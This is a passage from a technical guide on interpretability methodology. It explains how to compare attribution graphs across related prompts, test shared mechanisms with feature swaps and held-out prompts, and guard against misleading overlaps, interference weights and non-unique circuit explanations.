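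The simplest option is to ignore positions and count a feature as present if it appears anywhere in the graph. This is fine for listing features, but the researcher also has to combine each feature's scores across tokens. If an important feature's edges add 5 at one token and subtract 5 at another, its total score is zero. Summing absolute values prevents that but can favour features with small scores at many tokens. A feature with a score of 0.1 at each of twelve tokens gets a total of 1.2 and outranks one with a score of 1.0 at the only token that matters.

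*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured both problems in circuits of attention heads and MLPs. It used the GPT-2 task of choosing between two names, as in the sentence about John and Mary. Each problem changed about 17% of the connections ranked in the top 1%. Changing the sample of prompts while keeping the method fixed changed only about 4%.

Their solution is to divide each prompt into spans and label each span by its role. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" has the role of subject. In a prompt about the Black Plague, the two words "Black Plague" have that role together. To score a connection between two roles, they add up the scores of all the connections between the tokens in those spans, then average over the prompts:

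g(e) = (1/|D|) Σₓ Σ gₓ(e′)

Here D is the set of prompts, and the inner sum runs over every token-level connection e′ in prompt x that belongs to the role-level connection e. On three tasks and two models, this method gave a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than ignoring positions. Role labels from a language model worked about as well as labels from people.

For attribution graphs, a node then becomes a pair such as "Texas feature, at the city's name". This is stricter than ignoring positions, and sometimes too strict. Haklay and colleagues require the roles to come in the same order in every prompt, which rules out the third Dallas prompt. One could drop this rule when only counting shared nodes, but word order may also change the position at which the model computes something, because each token can draw only on earlier ones. In the original prompt, "the capital of the state"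 comes before "Dallas", while the third prompt starts with "Dallas". The model might retrieve Texas at a later word in the third prompt, so the two graphs could differ in position and both be correct.

The loosest option is to match supernodes. Two graphs agree if both contain a "Texas" group between a "Dallas" group and a "say Austin" group, even if the groups have no features in common. This comes closest to what people mean by "the same explanation". But it depends entirely on the labels. A person who has just labelled one graph will tend to find the same groups in the next, so the second graph should be labelled by someone who hasn't seen the first.

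### Overlap, by count and by influence

Once the researcher has chosen how to match, the usual measure for nodes is the overlap from the section on known circuits: the number of shared features divided by the number in either graph. Consider a hypothetical example. The graph of the original Dallas prompt has 40 features, the graph of the light rewording has 50, and they share 18. Together they contain 40 + 50 − 18 = 72 different features, so

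overlap = 18 / 72 = 0.25

By itself this number means very little. Suppose the graph of the Oakland prompt also has 50 features and shares 15 with the original. That pair has the same wording but a different fact, and its overlap is

overlap = 15 / 75 = 0.20

So most of the agreement in the first pair probably comes from the wording. The researcher can check by listing which of the 18 shared features also appear in the Oakland graph. If all 15 are among the 18, only the other three could relate to Dallas, Texas or Austin.

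The control is a little too strict, because the answer to the Oakland prompt is also a capital. Some of those 15 features may be part of the mechanism, such as the ones that promote capitals in general. A prompt like "Fact: the governor of the state containing Dallas is" would help to separate these features from the rest, since it keeps the sentence structure and the state but its answer isn't a capital.

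Counting treats a feature that barely survived pruning like one that the whole answer depends on. The alternative is to weight each feature by its influence. Let u_f and v_f be feature f's share of the total influence in the two graphs, or zero where it is absent:

weighted overlap = Σ min(u_f, v_f) / Σ max(u_f, v_f)

The shares in each graph add up to one, so if the minimums add up to m, the maximums add up to 2 − m. Suppose the 15 features common to all three graphs contribute 0.3 to m in both comparisons, and the three other features shared by the Dallas pair add 0.2 to m for that pair. The weighted overlaps are then 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 for the rewording and 0.3/1.7 = 0.18 for the control. Weighting makes the gap much wider here because the three features, though few, are influential. With other numbers, weighting could have closed the gap.

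Error nodes should stay in the totals and count as unshared. Otherwise two graphs could overlap perfectly even when error nodes supply half of the influence in each. Comparing the signs of the edges also helps, because influence ignores them. Without this comparison, a feature that promotes the answer on one prompt and suppresses it on the other would count as agreement.

### Edges and paths

The same formulas work for edges if we replace features with pairs of features. Edge overlap is usually lower than node overlap, since two graphs can share an edge only if they share the features at both ends.

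Whole paths are harder to compare, because a graph contains a huge number of them and one missing feature breaks every path that runs through it. It makes more sense to work with groups and ask how much of the influence of "Dallas" on the output passes through Texas. The researcher computes the influence B(output, Dallas) as usual, removes the Texas features from the matrix A without rescaling the rest, and computes the influence again to get B′:

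share through Texas = 1 − B′(output, Dallas) / B(output, Dallas)

In a made-up example, removing the Texas features lowers the influence from 0.30 to 0.12 in the original prompt's graph and from 0.25 to 0.11 in the reworded prompt's graph, so the shares are 60% and 56%. These graphs agree on the route even if they share few individual features. The measure also bears directly on the claim that the model reaches its answer through Texas, which node overlap doesn't.

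### What to compare an overlap with

Random chance is a weak baseline. Two graphs with 40 and 50 features chosen at random from a pool of 1,000 would share two features on average, for an overlap of about 0.02. The Oakland control in the example has roughly ten times that overlap, even though it doesn't share the fact. Real dictionaries have far more than 1,000 features, so the overlap expected by chance is even lower.

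A score of 1 is also an unfair standard, because graphs of 40 and 50 features can't overlap by more than 40/50 = 0.80, and even tiny changes to a prompt will move some features across the pruning threshold. Researchers need to know how much two graphs differ when nothing important has changed.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows how useful such reference points are. It used Haklay and colleagues' method to trace the circuits that language models use to rate text. To find a realistic ceiling, it traced each circuit once on each half of the data and got an edge overlap of 65–80%. Circuits for different but related rating tasks overlapped by 24–49%, and random sets of edges by 0.7–5%.

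Rewording the instructions gave overlaps close to the ceiling. On one task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the overlap was 74.9%, slightly above the 65–70% between two halves of the same data. Renaming the field labels in the prompt, such as the word that introduces each sentence, lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. In the worst case, it fell to about the overlap with a different task. Someone who compared the overlaps only with chance would have called all of these circuits stable.

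These circuits pool many prompts, so the data could be split into halves. A single prompt can't be split this way, but a researcher can get a similar ceiling on agreement by making a trivial change to the prompt, such as removing "Fact:" from the start, and comparing the two graphs.

### Four kinds of factual question

Birardi and Paulo measured agreement on a larger scale, in Gemma 2 2B with a cross-layer transcoder. Their questions are about state capitals, book authors, company founders and painters' first names. They describe the experiment as a test of stability across phrasings, with five differently worded prompts for each of 97 entities, and report overlaps for 1,592 pairs.

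The pairs appear to consist of prompts about different entities, such as Dallas and Oakland, rather than rewordings of the same prompt. The state capitals account for 1,225 pairs, which is exactly the number of ways to pair 50 different states (50 × 49 / 2), and the counts for the other three domains fit the same formula. If so, the overlaps show what graphs share when the type of question stays the same and the fact changes. They are therefore good controls, but they aren't evidence that a graph stays similar when its prompt is reworded.

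| Domain | Overlap, all layers | Early layers | Late layers | Same role | Regrouped | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.293 | 76.6% | 16.2% | 7.3% |
| Authors | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.184 | 47.5% | 12.8% | 39.7% |
| Founders | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 65.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% |
| Painters | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.212 | 71.0% | 9.9% | 19.1% |

An overlap of 0.465 between questions with different answers is high. Without this control, a researcher could mistake an overlap of 0.45 between two phrasings of the Dallas question for evidence of something specific to Dallas.

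The early layers overlap more than the late ones in every domain, which makes sense if early features respond to the wording and late features promote the answer. This suggests a sharper test than a single overlap score. If the graphs capture the mechanism, two prompts with the same wording but different facts should agree early and diverge late, as they do here. Two prompts that express the same fact in very different words should also share few early features and many late ones.

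The last three columns classify the features that appear in both graphs of a pair by the supernodes to which Birardi and Paulo's method assigned them. "Same role" means that the feature was in the same supernode in both graphs. "Regrouped" means that it moved to the corresponding supernode for the other entity, for example from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento". "Inconsistent" means that the two supernodes were unrelated. Birardi and Paulo suspect that the high inconsistency rate for authors comes partly from how their method matches literary names.

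They count regrouping as appropriate, but it can also be a sign of a bad label. In the Dallas and Oakland graphs, 15 features moved from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento". A feature that promotes both cities can't be specific to Austin. It more likely promotes capitals, or city names in general, and something else must determine which city the model names. Four features also moved from "Texas" to "California". If a diagram of the Dallas prompt relied on those four, its most important step would be mislabeled, and nobody could discover the error from the Dallas graph alone.

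That pair of graphs shares 148 features out of 265, an overlap of 0.56. The 119 shared features that have the same role in both graphs carry about half of the influence in each. But Birardi and Paulo found that this pair, which they had started with, agrees more closely than about 93% of the other state pairs do. This is a good reason to report the distribution over all pairs and not just the first one examined.

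Birardi and Paulo report that individual features had very similar activation patterns across phrasings and peaked on the same word in 85–98% of cases. This supports the labels, though a feature can fire on the same word every time without having the same effect on the answer.

### One hundred prompts per concept

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, compared graphs across 100 prompts for each of four concepts: toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. Their graphs don't explain an output token. They explain the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from the model's activations. For a concept direction θ and a residual stream vector x, the score is

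S = θᵀx

and the graph traces which features raised or lowered it.

The graphs differed a lot from prompt to prompt, but some features recurred. Palit and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the probe's score from which features are active. The features most important to this prediction appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The researchers conclude that many different circuits share a stable core.

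Such a core probably exists, but 6 to 21 is a generous estimate of how much it stands out. A feature that appears on only one prompt in a hundred does little to predict scores on the other 99, so selecting the best predictors also selects features that recur. Most features in a large dictionary are rare, so randomly chosen features are a weak baseline. It would be fairer to choose the features on half of the prompts, count how often they appear on the other half, and compare them with features that are equally common in ordinary text.

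The more serious problem is that it is unclear what the recurring features represent. One feature appeared in 87 of the 100 sentiment graphs, but it fired almost equally on positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues conclude that it detects the style of film reviews, since all the sentiment prompts were film reviews. It is also one of the two most important features in the toxicity graphs, but there they describe it as firing on expletives and slurs, so at least one of the two descriptions must be incomplete.

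A control group doesn't always solve this. One feature seemed to represent reasoning because it appeared in the graphs of 71 prompts that required reasoning and in none of those that required only recall. However, it fires on phrases such as "formal or casual", so it seems to detect questions that offer two options. The reasoning and recall prompts came from separate collections of questions that differ in style. Either-or questions that need no reasoning would have been a better control.

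Palit and colleagues also compared the truthfulness graphs with the reasoning graphs. The overlap never exceeded 0.07, which they place within the low range they also saw among graphs of a single concept. If graphs of the same concept overlap about as little, the low overlap between the two concepts isn't evidence that they use different circuits.

### When the graphs disagree

Graphs can have low agreement without being wrong. The easiest explanation to check is pruning. A feature may have just enough influence to be kept in one graph and slightly too little in the other. If the missing feature is present in the unpruned graph with similar influence, the pruning threshold caused the disagreement. Repeating the comparison at several thresholds will show how much the overlap depends on that choice.

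The model may also use different mechanisms for different prompts. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using a task in which the model chooses between two names. They wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. For each prompt that the model got right, they traced a separate circuit through the model's attention heads and MLPs, without using a transcoder. They then grouped the prompts by how much their circuits overlapped.

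They found no single circuit for the task in any of three models. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the order of the names hardly mattered and the circuits grouped by wording. In Gemma 2 2B, neither name order nor wording explained much of the difference between circuits, and two prompts with the same wording had circuits almost as different as two prompts chosen at random.

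So rewording a prompt can change the circuit even when the task and the answer stay the same. An average over all the prompts would have hidden this, and a researcher who expected one circuit might have blamed the method for the differences. In the two smaller models, the differences followed a pattern. If graphs fall into groups that match a property of the prompts, the model probably treats those prompts differently. Scattered differences, as in Gemma, are harder to interpret.

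The groups were also much clearer when Franco and colleagues compared the signal each connection carried than when they compared only heads or connections. However, different heads sometimes played similar roles in different groups, so some of the circuits may be more alike than their overlap suggests.

If neither pruning nor a pattern in the prompts explains the disagreement, the graphs themselves may be wrong. The interventions described earlier can test each graph on its own prompt. If both graphs pass, the model probably does use different mechanisms for the two prompts. If one fails, that graph may be unfaithful. Large error nodes where the graphs diverge also suggest that the transcoder missed something on one of the prompts.

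### Features that are too narrow

The remaining explanation is that the transcoder has split one concept into many features. The clearest case is the twelve prompts described earlier, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" even though no feature is active on all of them.

The last step of all twelve graphs could contain a supernode labelled "say 'during'", so the graphs would agree perfectly at the supernode level. But two of those supernodes might have no features in common, which would give a feature overlap of zero. Neither number is enough to determine whether the model has a single way of producing the word or a different one for each kind of sentence.

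Larger transcoders generally reconstruct the model better, but their features are narrower, so a better transcoder can produce graphs that agree less. Comparing overlaps from transcoders of different sizes is therefore misleading, and low overlap from a very large one is weak evidence of anything.

A related problem is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature fires in place of a broader one on some inputs. A feature for American cities might fire on every city except New York and Los Angeles, because those two have features of their own. If one prompt in a family mentions New York, its graph will lack a feature that the other prompts' graphs share, even though the model may process New York the same way as the other cities.

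If a feature is missing from the second graph, a researcher can check for splitting by looking for a substitute at about the same layer that writes in nearly the same direction and feeds into the same later features. Counting substitutes as matches raises the overlap for both the related prompts and the control pairs, so the researcher has to recompute both. The researcher can also repeat the comparison with a smaller transcoder, whose broader features may recur where the narrow ones didn't. Testing whether two narrow features have the same function requires experiments that move features from one prompt to another.

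### When agreement comes from the transcoder

High agreement can also mislead, because every graph in the comparison comes from the same transcoder. If the transcoder gets a step wrong on one prompt, it will tend to get it wrong on all of them. In an extreme example, the XOR network described earlier, the cross-layer transcoder skipped the intermediate step on all 16 inputs, so the graphs would all omit it. If an intervention contradicts a graph, the graph's agreement with others therefore doesn't show that it is faithful.

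Part of the agreement between edges is also automatic. When two features are at the same token with no attention head in between, the edge's weight per unit of activation is the same on every prompt, apart from normalisation. If both features are active in both graphs, the edge between them is in both too, whether or not the model uses that connection. Edges between tokens depend on each prompt's attention patterns, so agreement on those is slightly more informative.

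Features that fire on almost any input also raise the overlap between every pair of graphs, because they appear in all of them. This is one reason to include an unrelated prompt in the family. The researcher can remove the features it shares with the other prompts and see how much agreement is left.

A stronger check is to repeat the comparison with a second transcoder, or with a graph made of neurons. The features will be different, so they can't usefully be matched between the two, but the pattern of agreement should be similar. If the two Dallas phrasings have similar graphs under the first transcoder and the Oakland prompt has a less similar one, the same should be true under the second. The researcher can compute the overlap for every pair of prompts under each method and correlate the two lists. A low correlation would mean that the overlaps from at least one method reflect something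 other than how the model handles the prompts.

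## Testing whether one mechanism holds across a family of prompts

To test whether prompts share a mechanism, researchers can move features from one prompt to another and check whether the model's answer changes to match. This is more direct than comparing graphs, because even close overlap between the graphs for many state capitals wouldn't prove that the model always works out the state first. Researchers also pool the graphs of many prompts, or read the transcoder's weights, which don't depend on the prompt. Neither method tests the original model, so both are better for suggesting general claims than for confirming them.

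### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues first tested the Dallas graph on the prompt it was built from. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. So the model seems to represent the state and the request for a capital separately.

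These results give little evidence about other states, so the researchers built a graph for the same question about Oakland. In that graph, California features took the place of the Texas ones. When the researchers then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap tests whether the second half of the mechanism maps a state to its capital. If it returns Austin for Texas, it should return Sacramento for California, even though the prompt still mentions Dallas. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce Sacramento. However, the swap doesn't show how much the normal answer depends on Texas, because it may overpower a shortcut that usually contributes a lot.

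Lindsey and colleagues made similar swaps with other places. To change the answer, they had to insert some features more strongly than others, all of them for places that aren't US states. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit, which would make sense if the mechanism mainly handles states. But a stronger insertion is also weaker evidence, as we saw with steering.

It would help to report the lowest swap strength that changes the answer, as a multiple of the features' activation on the prompt they came from. At a multiple of 1, the rest of the model receives a signal of normal size. Hanna and colleagues used a multiple of 10 for their swap in Gemma 2 2B. Their result shows that the California features can redirect the answer, but not that they would do so at normal strength.

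The choice of features matters as much as the strength. Moving only the California features leaves the model to compute the capital, whereas moving "say Sacramento" as well would supply the answer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports a swap between book authors that removed 11 features and amplified 63, which raised the probability of "Suzanne" to about 95%. The model then named *The Hunger Games*, the right book for the new author. But most of the amplified features either promoted "Suzanne" or related to *The Hunger Games*, so the swap is weak evidence that the model computed either one.

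### Planning a rhyme

Research on rhyme has tested a claim from one model on many prompts and on other models. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the probability of the last word only when they did it at the line break.

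They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the planned words. "The model plans its rhymes" is therefore too general a conclusion, even for this model.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning:

- Forward planning: an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later, and not just as the next token.
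- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write a context in which the word or concept fits.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas". That could be forward planning but probably not backward planning, since the model can output "is" without having computed the capital.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows it, so a model can choose the article reliably only if it already represents "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

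To study many prompts, they identified planning features automatically. A feature counted if it was active on the prompt's last word and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly. Setting these features to zero on prompts the model had answered correctly made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five on prompts it had got wrong made "an" much more likely. Both changes had almost no effect when the right answer was "a".

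The planning features mattered for only part of the prompt family. The model can write "a" by default, and it needs the planned word mainly to override that default. A researcher who studied only "accountant" might have assumed the same mechanism determines every article.

The effects on "an" also shrank considerably when Hanna and Ameisen held the model's other features fixed. This suggests that the planning features work partly through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an", as the graphs show.

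### Rhyming without writing towards the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets using 985 first lines on 43 topics. The larger Qwen-3 models have features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, other features make the model attend back to that position and retrieve the sound.

The researchers multiplied these rhyme features by −3 and added the rhyme features of a randomly chosen couplet at seven times their original activation. In the larger models, the second line then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time. This is reasonable, since even the best model rhymed only about 60% of the time without steering. The rhyme features therefore meet the condition for forward planning.

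To test backward planning, they removed the last word from the line the model had written under steering and from the line it had written without steering, then asked the steered model to complete each. If the model had written the first line towards the new rhyme, the steered model should have found a rhyming word more often for that line than for the second. The success rates were about the same, so there was little sign of backward planning.

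Hanna and Ameisen did find some planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word was active before the model wrote that word. When they steered such features in simple stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase, such as "in the night", to accommodate the word. They conclude that the models don't have one circuit for all planning tasks. A model may plan only where planning often improves its predictions, as with "an".

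Models can even differ in where they store the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) found a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B that fires on words rhyming with "night" and on the line break after them. Steering the rhyme works at both positions. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't pick out that line break, and steering the rhyme at the line break doesn't work either.

The transcoder can make a result harder to reproduce. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested Anthropic's claim about the line break on open models and open CLTs, and redirected the rhyme in two of seven settings. The effect size varied by six orders of magnitude between CLTs. The models were also 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the failures could come from either the models or the transcoders.

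Swapping activations without a transcoder is one way to separate these explanations. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) replaces the model's whole vector at one position and layer with the vector from a run heading for a different rhyme. If this redirects the rhyme, the paper calls that position and layer a causally active planning site. The test doesn't depend on the transcoder's features, but the vector may carry much more than the rhyme. It is therefore sensible to use whole-vector swaps to find the site, then swap individual features to find out what matters there.

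### Pooling the graphs

Running interventions on every prompt takes time, so researchers may want to combine the graphs first and test only what recurs. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, released a tool that does this as part of a method for finding the features involved in a fact. The method edits a fact in the model's weights, for example moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and uses the same CLT to build graphs before and after the edit. It gives high scores to features whose activation and influence change a lot.

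For one fact in several wordings, the tool pools these scores as follows:

1. Add up a feature's scores over all the tokens where it appears in a prompt.
2. Divide by the prompt's median score, so that no prompt dominates just because its scores are large.
3. Discard any feature that moves up on some prompts and down on others.
4. Combine the remaining scores with a power mean.

If Φ(p) is a feature's score on prompt p and there are m prompts, the power mean is

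pooled score = ((1/m) Σ Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Friedman and Song use ρ = ½ for a score they call breadth, which favours features that recur across wordings. For peak, which favours features that score very high on any one wording, they use ρ = 2. An example with invented scores on four prompts shows the difference:

| Scores | Ordinary average | Breadth | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
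| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |

These features have the same ordinary average, but the consistent one ranks first by breadth and last by peak. Friedman and Song didn't evaluate the pooling tool, so it isn't yet clear whether pooled scores predict the effects of interventions better than single-prompt scores do.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a model answers two of the four prompts through the state and the other two with a memorised shortcut. A state feature might score 2, 2, 0, 0 and a shortcut feature 0, 0, 2, 2. Their pooled scores are identical, so the combined graph would show both routes at the same strength. A reader would probably conclude that the model uses them in parallel, although it uses only one on each prompt.

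This problem occurs in practice. The circuits that Franco and colleagues traced in GPT-2 Small fell into separate groups, so it makes sense to keep each prompt's scores, look for groups, and then pool the graphs within each group.

Dropping features with inconsistent directions can also remove part of the mechanism. Someone who applied the same rule to ordinary graphs might define a feature's direction as the sign of its effect on the right answer. The rule would then discard a feature that promotes whichever name came first, because that feature would help on half of the prompts and hurt on the others. Breadth has a different weakness, since it gives low scores to narrow features, such as those that each promote "during" in only some contexts.

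A high breadth score can also be misleading. Friedman and Song compared the top features from 25 edits to Gemma 2 2B. One feature that promotes French words appeared in all four edits involving French facts and in no others. Another appeared in 12 unrelated edits and had no clear meaning. It was active at the token and in the layers where the editing method makes its changes, so it probably reflects the editing rather than any fact. A recurring feature supports a general claim only if it appears in the cases the claim covers and is absent from others.

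### Virtual weights

The third approach avoids individual prompts altogether. As mentioned earlier, part of the connection between two features at the same token is the same on every prompt. This part is the virtual weight, which Ameisen and colleagues define for a CLT as

V(s→t) = (Σ d_s(ℓ)) · e_t

Here d_s(ℓ) is the vector that the source feature s writes to the MLP output at layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of the target feature t. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's. On any prompt, the edge between the features is the source's activation times V, plus whatever attention heads carry between them.

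The virtual weights could in principle give a wiring diagram that covers all prompts. But millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular. Two unrelated features may have a large virtual weight between them just because their vectors overlap. If the features are never active together, this weight never affects the model. Such connections are called interference weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs of single prompts.

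Ameisen and colleagues found the problem in their 18-layer model. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. They corrected for this by using how often and how strongly two features are active together:

corrected weight = V(s→t) · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where a_s and a_t are the activations and E is the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's. Some invented numbers show what the correction does:

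| Connection | V | Weighted activation of source | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" to "say Austin" | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| "chess" to "say Austin" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A feature active on most text to "say Austin" | 0.05 | 40 | 2 |

The correction removes the accidental connection from "chess". After Ameisen and colleagues applied it to the games feature, many more of the feature's top connections made sense. But as the last row shows, a tiny weight can rank as high as an important one if its source is active enough.

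The correction also handles suppression badly. If features for well-known people always switch off the "can't answer" features, the two are never active together, so the corrected weight is zero, even though the connection explains why the model answers.

### Reading one domain at a time

Another remedy is to keep only the features that are active in a narrow domain. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, features for totals ending in 5 receive input from features for "_6 + _9", as in the graph for 36 + 59, but also from features for 7 + 8.

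This extends the explanation from one sum to many, but only in the transcoder. It doesn't show that the model itself adds 37 and 58 in this way. If it does, suppressing the feature for 7 + 8 should disrupt the last digit of 37 + 58 but not that of 36 + 59, which a researcher can test next.

### Interference in a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026) were the first to measure how interference weights affect a trained language model's predictions. They replaced the MLP of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters with a transcoder, then wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

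They measured the effectiveness and helpfulness of these weights. A weight's effectiveness is how much the model's predictions would change without it, estimated as a KL divergence. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". On the direct path from the current token to the output, the largest weight from "IN" promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moved "E" to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

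Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, compared with a final training loss of about 3.33. Removing the least effective 85% raised the loss by less than 0.1 nats. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Reading a model from its weights remains hard, because keeping 15% of the 331 million weights still leaves about 50 million for a single layer. Nearly half of the sampled weights were helpful on average, so a better way of detecting interference probably wouldn't reduce that number much. Turner and colleagues think researchers need better units than the current tokens and features. For now, a large virtual weight is a reason to test a connection on real prompts, but not evidence that the model uses that connection.

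### A component may do more than one task shows

Even if a mechanism holds across a whole prompt family, its parts may do other things on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for examining attention heads on a broad sample of text, and reports that a head's overall behaviour rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

One attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was known to help measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the examples nor the attributions had revealed this limit.

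Another head does more than its known task of selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, as in the World War II example. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant, including in dialogues and sentiment classification. The researchers think this is probably one general behaviour, but they can't yet define it precisely enough to test.

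A third head shows that a high success rate on a template can mislead. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each claimed five cities were in the same country, when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any other. Yet many of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text didn't clearly fit this pattern, and some had nothing to do with places. The 98% is good evidence of how the head behaves on sentences of this kind, but not of its role in general.

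How much this matters depends on the claim. The first head can help measure line width even if it also processes years. But someone who wants to remove the head to change how the model breaks lines needs to know that it also processes years.

### Testing on held-out prompts

A researcher who has looked at a prompt while developing an explanation can't use the same prompt as an independent test of it. It is therefore best to divide the prompt family before building any graphs. For state capitals, a reasonable procedure would be:

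1. Set aside some of the states, with every prompt about them, and at least one wording that appears nowhere in the development set.
2. Use the remaining prompts to write the claim, including the prompts to which it should apply. One version would be "when asked for the capital of the state containing a city, the model activates features for the state, and these determine which capital it names".
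3. Still on those prompts, fix a rule for finding the state features, the strength and layers of the intervention, and what counts as success.
4. Apply all of this unchanged to the held-out prompts.
5. Run the same intervention on prompts where the claim predicts a different result or no effect.
6. Report every held-out prompt, including those on which the rule found no features.

Dividing the prompts by state is important because if the development and test sets contain different wordings of the Dallas question, the test may only show that the Texas features work on both wordings. It also matters to fix a rule for finding features instead of a list of features, because a new state needs new features. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding planning features is a good example, since someone else could apply it without deciding case by case.

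The prompts in step 5 help to show what the moved features represent. Suppose that the researcher replaces the Texas features with California features, as in the original experiment:

| Prompt | Normal answer | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: the capital of the state containing Houston is | Austin | Sacramento |
| Fact: the largest city in the state containing Dallas is | Houston | Los Angeles |
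| Dallas is a city in the state of | Texas | California |
| The opposite of "small" is | large | large |

If the model answers "Sacramento" to the question about the largest city, the moved features probably promote that word directly instead of representing California. If it also gives "Sacramento" as the opposite of "small", the intervention is strong enough to force that answer to any question. Prompts that ask for a capital would not reveal either problem.

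For other facts, the CounterFact dataset that Friedman and Song used is a useful starting point. It includes rewordings of each fact and prompts about different subjects that have the same answer. A mechanism proposed for how the model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris should recur on the rewordings, but the steps specific to the tower should be absent when the prompt is about another landmark in Paris.

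The number of held-out prompts limits how general the conclusion can be. If an intervention succeeds on n out of n prompts drawn at random from the family, the 95% lower bound on its true success rate is 0.05^(1/n). For 20 prompts, this is 86%, so even a perfect result is consistent with the mechanism failing on about one prompt in seven. The bound applies only to the family the prompts were drawn from, so a bound from 20 questions about US states does not cover questions about Canadian provinces.

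If the failures have something in common, the researcher can narrow the claim. For example, the swap might work only for states whose capital isn't their largest city. But the researcher needs new prompts to test the narrower claim, because they used the held-out ones to write it.

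## Ruling out chance and rival explanations

A claim about how the model gets its answers can hold on every held-out prompt and still be wrong, because a different explanation may predict the same results. Telling them apart requires an experiment for which the explanations predict different results. An arbitrary set of features might also produce the same effect, so the test needs a baseline that measures how often this happens.

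### One small network, 85 perfect circuits

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards for a circuit leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to run every possible subcircuit with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 subcircuits that always gave the right answer.

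They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and counted the readings in which the gate's output was consistent with the neuron's activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one tiny network.

Many of these explanations are similar, since the researchers counted the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations. But the algorithm wasn't unique either. Two ways of building XOR from simpler gates both matched the network perfectly, even when the researchers swapped intermediate values between inputs.

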